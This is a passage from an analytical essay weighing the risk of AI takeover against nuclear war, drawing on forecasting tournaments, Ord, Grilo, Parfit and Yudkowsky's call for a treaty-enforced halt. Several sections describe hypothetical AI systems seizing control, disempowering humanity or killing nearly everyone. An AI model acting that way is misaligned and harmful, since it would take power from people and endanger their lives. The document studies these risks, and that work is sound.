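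In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, only about a fifth of the 21 people who answered the question counted disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny and came from people who already follow the subject, but it suggests that people who give the same probability of "doom" may be forecasting different events. One critic of the poll thought the comfortable scenarios were unstable, because people who are powerless, useless and in the way usually end up dead. That is a real danger if the AI's goals can drift, but an AI that reliably kept its goals might protect people for as long as it existed.

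A nuclear war that killed 80% of people would cause about 6.6 billion deaths. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today should consider it far worse than an AI takeover that killed nobody. But the war's survivors and their descendants could rebuild and decide how to live, while people under the AI and their descendants would never make that decision. Someone would rank the takeover as the greater catastrophe only if they valued humanity's long-term future highly enough to outweigh billions of deaths.

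The argument that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear war doesn't strictly require extinction. Armstrong's contrast between a disaster that ends and a cause that persists applies to power as well as to survival. Premises 3 and 4 are much easier to defend in this version, because the AI only has to keep control, which would help it with almost any goal. Premise 5 is harder to defend, because more people will agree that killing everyone is uniquely bad than that a comfortable life without power is worse than a nuclear war.

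Advocates should therefore say which version they are using. Shulman objected to telling the public that AI will almost certainly kill them if the likelier result is survival with a small share of the universe, because most people care more about their families' lives than about distant galaxies. He compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, because he thinks people are unlikely to survive in this way and doubts that they would care so little about the galaxies if they reflected. Greenblatt and Christiano think a takeover would be bad enough to avoid on either view.

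Disempowerment also doesn't require an unaligned AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could lose control gradually, without a takeover, by delegating more and more decisions. *Misalignment or misuse?* warns that a few people with sole control of an obedient AI could dominate everyone else. Their rule might last as long as an AI's, because their AI could watch for rebels and would never grow old. Billions of people would survive this human-caused disaster, but humanity might never recover. The version of the argument about power therefore distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons more clearly than it distinguishes unaligned AI from people who use AI.

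## Forecasts that put AI and nuclear war side by side

A few groups have estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI and from nuclear weapons using the same definitions for both. If they also give separate figures for mass death and extinction, readers can see how far the groups accept Armstrong's claim that a nuclear war would leave survivors and an AI would not.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, mostly less than two years ahead. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

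Participants first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last round, each mixed team read another team's arguments before its members gave their final forecasts. Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for good explanations. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

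In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, which today would be about 830 million. Extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI forecasts come from Rose Hadshar's account, and the nuclear forecasts come from the institute's own. The last column divides the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast.

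| Hazard and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |

Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome.

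### Do forecasters accept the ceiling?

The ratio approximates the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, ends in extinction. On these figures, forecasters largely accept premise 1 for nuclear weapons, since they see at least a 93% chance that more than 5,000 people would survive a nuclear catastrophe. They think an AI catastrophe is four to ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. But they don't accept Armstrong's view that the last survivors would soon be dead, because they see at least a 75% chance that people would survive an AI catastrophe.

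An earlier group's estimates were much closer to Armstrong's view. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median estimates were 5% for a superintelligent AI killing a billion people and also 5% for it killing everyone. For nuclear wars, they were 10% for killing a billion people and 1% for killing everyone.

The tournament's ratio for AI covers other disasters as well as AI takeovers. Some teams had in mind military AI that starts a nuclear war, or a disease that an AI releases by accident. Like other nuclear wars and pandemics, these would have difficulty reaching islands. If they make up much of the 2.13%, forecasters may put the chance of extinction well above 18% once an AI has full control. The experts' 25% therefore matches Greenblatt's estimate for a takeover only by coincidence.

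The nuclear ratio is surprisingly high. Even the superforecasters' 1.9% is about 200 to 2,000 times Oman's estimate for a severe nuclear winter. Their ratio for catastrophes by 2030 is only 0.2%, so they may have been thinking of future weapons. But even that 0.2%, which applies to arsenals much like today's, is 20 to 200 times Oman's estimate. Forecasters also disagreed widely about nuclear winter, and one team wrote that its severity was very unclear and very important to the answer.

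Dividing one median by another is a crude method because it can give a ratio that matches no forecaster's view. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.04% and 0.1%. Their individual ratios of extinction to catastrophe are 50%, 1% and 0.5%, so the median ratio is 1%. But dividing the median extinction forecast (0.1%) by the median catastrophe forecast (4%) gives 2.5%.

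The two expert rows also come from different groups, with about 30 AI specialists answering the AI questions and 13 nuclear specialists answering the nuclear ones. Differences between their forecasts could therefore partly reflect their professions. The superforecasters' rows are a fairer comparison because 88 of them answered both sets of questions.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on the format of the question. In a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader cited a survey of the public in which answers were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, but agreed that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of such unlikely events. If asking for percentages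 inflates the smallest estimates most, the true ratios are lower than those in the table. The nuclear ratio would probably fall furthest because it starts from the smallest number, and this would increase the contrast with AI.

The experts may not be typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed through months of debate about extinction may have been unusually worried about it.

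### "Killing all but 5,000"

According to one team's summary, the most common argument against extinction by AI was that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult". Hadshar collects several versions of it. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples, who do not depend on the rest of civilisation, number about 10,000. Another thought that even an AI with the goal of turning everything into paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw materials. A third compared people in remote places to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they could not threaten it.

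Forecasters made almost the same argument about nuclear war, pointing to the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands as places where people might survive. The argument is stronger for nuclear war, because an AI that ignored remote villages could still make the planet uninhabitable for them. A few teams considered such side effects, including an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting and one that cools the planet to suit its computers.

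The 5,000-person threshold also affects the answers. Under the tournament's rules, humanity would be extinct if only 4,000 healthy people survived together on a fertile island, but not if the 10,000 uncontacted people survived in their many separate groups.

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

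Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology. The institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, so the results don't show that the AI experts were right about extinction.

In a survey after the tournament, participants said how much their forecasts would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI here means AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So if progress since 2022 has made early AGI more likely, both groups should raise their forecasts by their own reasoning, though perhaps not by much. Even if AGI were certain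 to arrive by 2070, the median superforecaster would still give humanity a 99% chance of surviving the century.

In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the deaths of half of humanity. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, and the sceptics' estimates make AI look much safer in a comparison that stops at 2100 than in a longer one.

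By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The definition of AGI covers only work that is mainly non-physical.

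The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts of catastrophe, again defined as the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Experts attribute about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow case and about two thirds in the rapid case. The published results include no forecasts for extinction or for nuclear weapons, so they can't be used to update the ratios in the table.

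Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) provide the best recent figures for nuclear weapons in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

These answers fit poorly with the tournament's. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Two years later, superforecasters gave just over half that chance to a war that might be 80 times smaller, and five extra years can't explain the difference. The groups were not identical, and the tournament took place during the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when fear of nuclear war was high. Whatever the reason, the 4% in the table could easily be wrong by a factor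 of two or more.

### Ord's 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000

In the best-known comparison, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' estimate for AI is five times theirs, even though Hadshar describes Ord and the superforecasters as agreeing on the ratios between risks.

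Ord explained the AI figure in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. The 20% is a judgement that he did not calculate from other estimates.

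The estimate for nuclear war is low because of the argument that human-caused disasters leave survivors. Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that, with the arsenals of the time, there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. He thought nuclear risk had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*, because of the war in Ukraine, a probable new arms race and the loss of much of the funding for arms control work. The expiry of New START in 2026 further supports that view.

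Part of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters arises because Ord also counts futures in which people survive but no longer hold power, which an AI is much more likely than a nuclear war to cause. The rest comes from disagreement about what happens once very capable AI exists. Ord thinks humanity would then have a 20% chance of losing its future, while superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 even if AGI arrived by 2070.

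Ord's exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. Even that is a strong claim for AI, since his estimate would be off by an order of magnitude if the true figure were 1%.

### Grilo's 1 in 170 billion

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the food research organisation ALLFED, thinks Ord and the tournament greatly overestimated the risk from nuclear war. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, he puts the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 1 in 170 billion per year between 2025 and 2050. At that rate, the risk over a century would be 1.7 million times lower than Ord's figure, although Ord's figure also includes collapse without recovery.

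Grilo starts with a chain of three probabilities. Forecasts on the website Metaculus imply a 1.31% chance per year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war. Grilo then simulates how many weapons would follow, how many would hit cities and how much soot would rise, and finds a 4.22% chance that the world could no longer grow enough food for everyone, even if people shared it equally. Finally, he assumes that such a food shortage has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The result is an annual risk of

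$$0.0131 \times 0.0422 \times 10^{-6} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 1 in 1.8 billion. Grilo's other estimate extrapolates from records of combatants' deaths in past wars, and gives a chance of about 1 in 16 trillion per year that a war causes extinction. He combines the two by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 5.9 × 10⁻¹².

This last step greatly lowers the risk. If the two estimates are rival theories, each with a 50% chance of being right, the ordinary average is appropriate, and it is 47 times higher. The one-in-a-million figure is also 10 to 100 times lower than Oman's range, and it must be largely a judgement, because nobody has data on how often worldwide famines cause extinction.

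More seriously, Grilo's figure leaves almost no room for error. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that his approach is badly mistaken and Ord's 1 in 1,000 is correct, that alone adds one in a billion to the risk over a century, which is more than Grilo's whole estimate. He replies that a low number isn't automatically wrong, that history makes extinction by war look astronomically unlikely, and that unknown factors could lower the risk as well as raise it. But a risk this close to zero can rise far more than it can fall, and past wars are a weak guide to weapons that nobody has built yet.

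Grilo's chain still helps show where the disagreement lies. Changing the chance of nuclear war or the amount of soot could hardly raise his estimate by more than a factor of a hundred or so. Getting near Ord's figure requires believing that extinction is vastly more likely than one in a million once food runs short, or that future arsenals will be far worse. Grilo recommends that donors who want to prevent extinction support work on AI instead of nuclear war. If Ord is right about AI, that recommendation would hold even if Grilo's estimate were thousands of times too low.

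### AI researchers and Christiano's warning

Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures for AI than the superforecasters did, but they usually combine extinction with disempowerment. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would eventually cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The results are evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously. But because the survey didn't cover nuclear war and combined extinction with loss of power, it doesn't show whether they think AI is the greater threat or whether they expect anyone to survive.

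Recent public warnings have the same limitation. In *My views on “doom”* (2023), Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. Both statements are about how likely a takeover is. Christiano gives a takeover only about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, so someone could accept his warnings and still doubt premise 4.

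### Expected deaths

The tournament's figures allow a fuller calculation of expected deaths than Armstrong's rough numbers did. Let $P$ be the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, $r$ the chance that it kills everyone, and $d$ the average share of people who die in the other cases. With today's population,

$$\text{expected deaths} = 8.3 \text{ billion} \times P \times [\,r + (1-r)\,d\,]$$

The tournament gives $P$ and a rough value for $r$, but not $d$. The table starts from the assumption that a catastrophe that leaves survivors kills 30% of people on average, whether AI or nuclear weapons cause it, and then varies the inputs.

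| Inputs | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | 104 million | 75 million |
| Experts' medians | 231 million | 473 million |
| Superforecasters' medians, but an AI catastrophe always kills everyone | 104 million | 177 million |
| The same, and a nuclear catastrophe with survivors kills 80% | 267 million | 177 million |
| Superforecasters' medians, but a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe | 104 million | 353 million |

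On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war is the greater risk, even though an AI catastrophe would kill more people on average if it happened. In the fourth row, the clearest case, an AI catastrophe leaves no survivors, as Armstrong feared, but nuclear war still causes more expected deaths because it is nearly twice as likely and almost as deadly. With the superforecasters' original nuclear figures, an AI catastrophe that was certain to kill everyone would be the smaller risk if its probability were below about 1.25%.

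The last row uses the 2026 panel's estimate for rapid AI progress, which gives AI far more expected deaths than nuclear war. For nuclear war to rank first again, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would have to be nearly 14%, or nuclear war would have to be much deadlier. With the panel's 2% estimate for slow progress, expected deaths from AI would be about 71 million, and nuclear war would again be the greater risk.

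These totals are rough, because expected deaths should be calculated from average probabilities, and the tournament's medians don't reflect how high the highest forecasts were. But ordinary disagreements about the inputs are enough to change the ranking, and the most important is about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Better evidence about survivors could raise the AI figure in the first row from 75 million to at most 177 million, a factor of about 2.4. Using the panel's 10% instead of the superforecasters' 2.13% raises it by a factor of nearly five.

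## Killing nearly everyone and killing everyone: Parfit's comparison and its use in policy

A count of expected deaths gives the last few million deaths the same weight as any others. According to premise 5, they matter far more, because killing everyone is much worse than killing nearly everyone. The best-known defence of this premise is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

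Parfit's reason was that civilisation could have a very long future. It is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, such as the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, would regret the loss of future people's happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the highest achievements to lie ahead.

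Parfit assumed that a nuclear war could kill everyone, which looks doubtful for present weapons. That doesn't affect his moral comparison, which applies to any cause of death. But the comparison also assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would recover. If they never did, most of the future would already be lost when the 99% died, and killing the rest would add much less to the loss.

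A rough calculation shows how long the future has to be for Parfit to be right. Suppose that without a war the population stays at 8.3 billion, that after a war it grows by 1% a year until it returns to that level, and that every year of human life counts equally. Recovery from the loss of 99% of the population then takes about 460 years.

| How long humanity would otherwise last | Years of life lost if 99% die | Further years lost if the last 1% die too | Ratio |
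|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 2.3 trillion | 0.16 trillion | 0.07 |
| 1,000 years | 3.0 trillion | 5.3 trillion | 1.8 |
| 1 million years | 3.0 trillion | 8,300 trillion | 2,800 |
| 1 billion years | 3.0 trillion | 8.3 million trillion | 2.8 million |

The two losses are equal if humanity would otherwise last about 720 years. If its future would be shorter, the majority view is correct even for someone who counts future people fully. With Parfit's billion years, killing the last 1% is millions of times worse than killing the first 99%. The political theorist Matthew Rendall cites a similar estimate that a war that killed everyone would be roughly a million times worse than one that killed 99%.

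### People who never exist

Most of the years in the table belong to people not yet conceived, and many philosophers doubt that such people can lose anything that matters. In Jan Narveson's version of this view, we favour making people happy but are neutral about creating more happy people.

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) defends a careful form of it against Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. McMahan relies on a thought experiment by Jonathan Glover in which everyone takes a pill that makes them sterile but as well off as they can be. Nobody dies early and everybody alive benefits. If the result is still terrible, as McMahan believes, the explanation must involve the people who would have had good lives but will now never exist.

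Roberts accepts that merely possible people matter morally, and even that existing is better for a happy person than never existing. But she argues that a loss can count against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some point in that outcome. The harm to a child hit by a car can therefore count against the outcome in which it happens, while the loss to a child who is never conceived doesn't count against the outcome in which she never exists.

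McMahan replies that almost everyone thinks it is bad to create a child whose life will be miserable, and that if misery counts against creating someone, happiness should count in favour. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the world where she suffers, but a happy child who is never created doesn't exist in the world where she loses out. Her answer is consistent, but it will mostly persuade people who already find her rule about losses plausible.

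Parfit had another objection to views that count only harm to particular people. A country's energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a risky policy would produce different people from a safe one. If the risky policy eventually caused a catastrophe, the safe policy would not have been better for the victims, because they would never have been born under it. Choosing the risky policy still seems wrong. This is a good reason to care about whoever will live in the future, but it doesn't show that it would be bad if nobody lived then, because the victims in the example exist. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that handled all such cases.

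None of this makes extinction acceptable. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Going extinct through war or an AI attack would involve more than eight billion deaths, which is terrible on almost any view. The dispute is over whether being extinct, the absence of people afterwards, makes it worse. If it doesn't, the only difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is 83 million deaths on top of 8.2 billion, and premise 5 is false.

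Parfit's second group offers a more modest defense of the premise. Living people care about languages, traditions and unfinished scientific work, and want others to carry them on. Extinction would end all of these, even if people who are never born can't lose anything. It is hard to believe that this loss makes the last 1% of deaths a million times worse than the others, but it could easily make them much worse than 83 million ordinary deaths.

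### A short or unhappy future

The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that Parfit's conclusion is harder to defend if extinction is likely. If the chance of extinction is 10% every century, humanity will last only about another thousand years on average. Killing the last 1% of people would then be about twice as bad as killing the first 99%, a much smaller difference than Parfit claimed.

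The usual reply is that the danger is temporary, and that humanity will be much safer once it has learned to control its technology or settled other planets. There is little evidence for this prediction, but even a small chance that it is right matters a lot. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million-year future amounts to 8.3 trillion expected years of life, more than would be lost in a war that killed 99% of people.

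The future might also be bad. A utilitarian should want humanity to survive only if happiness will outweigh suffering, including animal suffering. Antinatalists oppose creating people even when their lives would be happy, a view McMahan and Roberts both find implausible. A better reply to pessimism is that nobody can reverse extinction, while survivors can improve a bad world or choose to have no children.

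AI adds a complication that Parfit did not discuss. If a nuclear war killed everyone, nothing would take humanity's place, but an AI that had killed everyone would still be running. Torres observes that "human extinction" has several meanings, and some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include non-biological descendants. If the AI were conscious and its existence went well, a utilitarian might conclude that much of the future's value had survived. If it were not conscious, the loss could be greater than after a nuclear war, because the AI could stop any other intelligent species from evolving on Earth and might take over other planets.

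### Counting only present lives

If only people now alive count, nuclear war ranks first on the superforecasters' medians, with about 104 million expected deaths against 75 million from AI. Now suppose that extinction also prevents $F$ future lives. With their extinction forecasts of 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons, AI ranks first when

$$75 \text{ million} + 0.0038F > 104 \text{ million} + 0.00074F$$

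This is true if $F$ is more than about 9.5 billion, which is roughly how many people are born in 70 years at today's birth rate. So on these forecasts, someone who cares about the next few generations as much as the present one should rank AI first, even if they have no view about the next billion years.

However large $F$ becomes, AI never counts for more than about five times as much as nuclear war, because that is the ratio between the two extinction forecasts. Astronomical estimates of future lives make both dangers seem far more important than ordinary problems such as poverty, but they have little effect on how the two dangers compare with each other.

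Roberts worries that if extinction is the worst possible outcome, preventing it could justify making many existing people much worse off, and those people could object. Reasonable precautions don't require such large sacrifices. Rendall reports that Richard Posner, an American judge, put the cost of human extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion in 2004. That was less than $100,000 for each person then alive, while American regulators valued preventing a single death at several million dollars. Present lives are therefore enough to justify spending a great deal on reducing the risk of extinction, but not unlimited sacrifices.

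### What most people think

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. The study replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the cause of the deaths open, and had the lesser catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying.

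In Britain, 1,251 people each answered one of five versions of the question, assigned at random. Of the 257 who saw the plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those, or 23%, thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater, so Parfit was right about what most people think.

The other versions tested possible explanations. One was about zebras instead of people, and in another the catastrophe sterilised its victims rather than killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The team repeated all five versions with 855 Americans and two of them with 196 Oxford students. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking then judged extinction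 uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted. The results mostly support this, although the increase among American participants in the sterilisation scenario was small enough to be due to chance. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit.

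The figures for the wonderful future support premise 5 less than they appear to, because participants in that version read that the future would be better than today "in every conceivable way", which critics of the premise doubt. The reminder is a fairer test, and it persuaded half of the British participants and fewer of the Americans. Parfit's own numbers might have persuaded fewer still, because his lesser catastrophe kills 99 times as many people as the final step to extinction, compared with four times as many in the experiment.

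The team also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In the plain version, 28 of them gave the expected ranking, and 24 of those 28 (86%) judged extinction uniquely bad. The people who work on these dangers therefore start from a moral view that most of the public doesn't share, at least before thinking about it for longer.

Later research has not repeated the three-outcome question with new samples, but its findings are consistent with the earlier results. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. About two thirds or slightly more in each sample said extinction within 100 years would be bad. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of American respondents agreed that reducing the risk should be society's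 very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked extinction risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

The median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5% but thought it would need to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. In one experiment, having participants first consider a danger to a city of a million people lowered the chance they required from 20% to 9.5% but didn't change how they ranked extinction against other issues. Training people to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either. A government that put preventing extinction first would probably struggle to persuade voters with arithmetic like Parfit's.

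### Yudkowsky's article in Time

People applied arguments about future generations to nuclear policy long before they applied them to AI. During the Cold War, people debated whether it was "better to be red than dead", meaning whether Soviet domination would be preferable to nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that the debate left out perhaps the most important consideration, the war's effect on everyone who would live later.

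In March 2023 Yudkowsky applied a similar ranking to AI. An open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he replied in Time magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that countries should track the specialised chips and be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted diplomats to state that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop the training.

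Yudkowsky's article doesn't call for threatening countries with nuclear weapons, though Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described it that way. Yudkowsky later explained that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and that he meant the risk of another country responding to a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. But he did intend the policy to apply even if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, so he knowingly accepted a real danger of nuclear war.

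Even if extinction is worse than nuclear war, this policy is justified only if the threat of force reduces the risk of extinction by enough to outweigh the added risk of nuclear war. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 80% of people and that enforcing the halt raises the chance of one by five percentage points, which adds about 330 million expected deaths. If enforcement also cuts the chance that AI kills everyone from 50% to 40%, it saves 830 million expected lives and is worth the risk. If it cuts that chance only from 1% to 0.8%, it saves 17 million and does far more harm than good.

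Neither result includes people not yet born. So the policy can make sense without premise 5 to someone who, like Yudkowsky, expects AI to kill everyone. The article cites children already alive, including one called Nina, and warns policymakers that their own children will die. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% would need premise 5 to reach the same conclusion. With a billion-year future at stake, even reducing the risk by 0.2 percentage points would outweigh the added risk of war, the kind of result that worries Roberts.

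Several other things must be true. The halt has to work, which means strikes must not drive the research underground or convince other governments that they need powerful AI to defend themselves. The war has to leave survivors who can recover, as premises 1 and 2 claim. Those survivors must not build the same AI a century or two later, or the war will only have postponed the extinction. And there must be no safer way to reduce the risk by a similar amount. The article is persuasive about what would follow from near-certain doom, but much less so about these practical conditions.

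Even if these conditions seem to hold, this kind of calculation is a dangerous basis for attacking a nuclear power. Leaders who believe that a catastrophe justifies such an attack may be wrong, and other countries can't easily tell a strike sincerely meant for safety from an ordinary act of war. A firm rule against such attacks guards against both mistakes.

One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the choice depended on the size of the risk, since nearly everybody would reject the proposals at about 1% and accept them at 50% or more. The commenter also feared that a halt would delay medical advances against ageing and lead to technological stagnation. Those harms would affect people alive now, so they matter most to readers who reject premise 5.

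Some readers thought Yudkowsky was just being honest about what a treaty involves. One argued that without enforcement only the most ethical developers would comply, leaving AI development to everyone else, and that enforcement ultimately means violence. That's true of most serious laws and treaties, but governments usually try inspections and sanctions first, and they have tolerated many violations of arms agreements to avoid war between nuclear powers.

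### The Stanford critique

Researchers who study nuclear weapons have also objected to comparing AI with nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, responds to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement by arguing that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack revives all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. It suggests nuclear winter as a better analogy, because the damage spreads through connected systems in complex and uncertain ways. According to the article, AI is already causing such damage through disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that make it harder to agree on what is real.

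The warning about all-or-nothing thinking applies well to Yudkowsky's proposal. If one outcome is so bad that nothing else matters, almost any risk seems worth taking to avoid it, and an opponent who reasons the same way will be very hard to deal with in a crisis.

The analogy with nuclear winter is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the pessimistic famine models the winter kills many times more people than the explosions do. The critique also concerns today's AI, whereas Armstrong and Yudkowsky are worried about systems that could defeat humanity. Even if disinformation is a serious problem now, we can't infer from that whether a superintelligence would leave survivors.

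### From airstrikes to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky had not always looked to governments to stop AI. In 2021 he challenged people who hoped to stop it through policy to start by banning research that makes viruses more dangerous, which he considered a much easier problem. In a later exchange about the Time article, he wrote that he was still no great optimist about policy, but "There is just nothing else left."

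His institute has since worked out the idea in much more detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025) compares several possible futures, including light regulation like today's, countries sabotaging each other's AI projects, and a single country gaining control of AI development. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except an internationally agreed halt, which governments would prepare for by building the technical and legal means to switch off dangerous AI.

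*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* followed in November 2025 with a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary.

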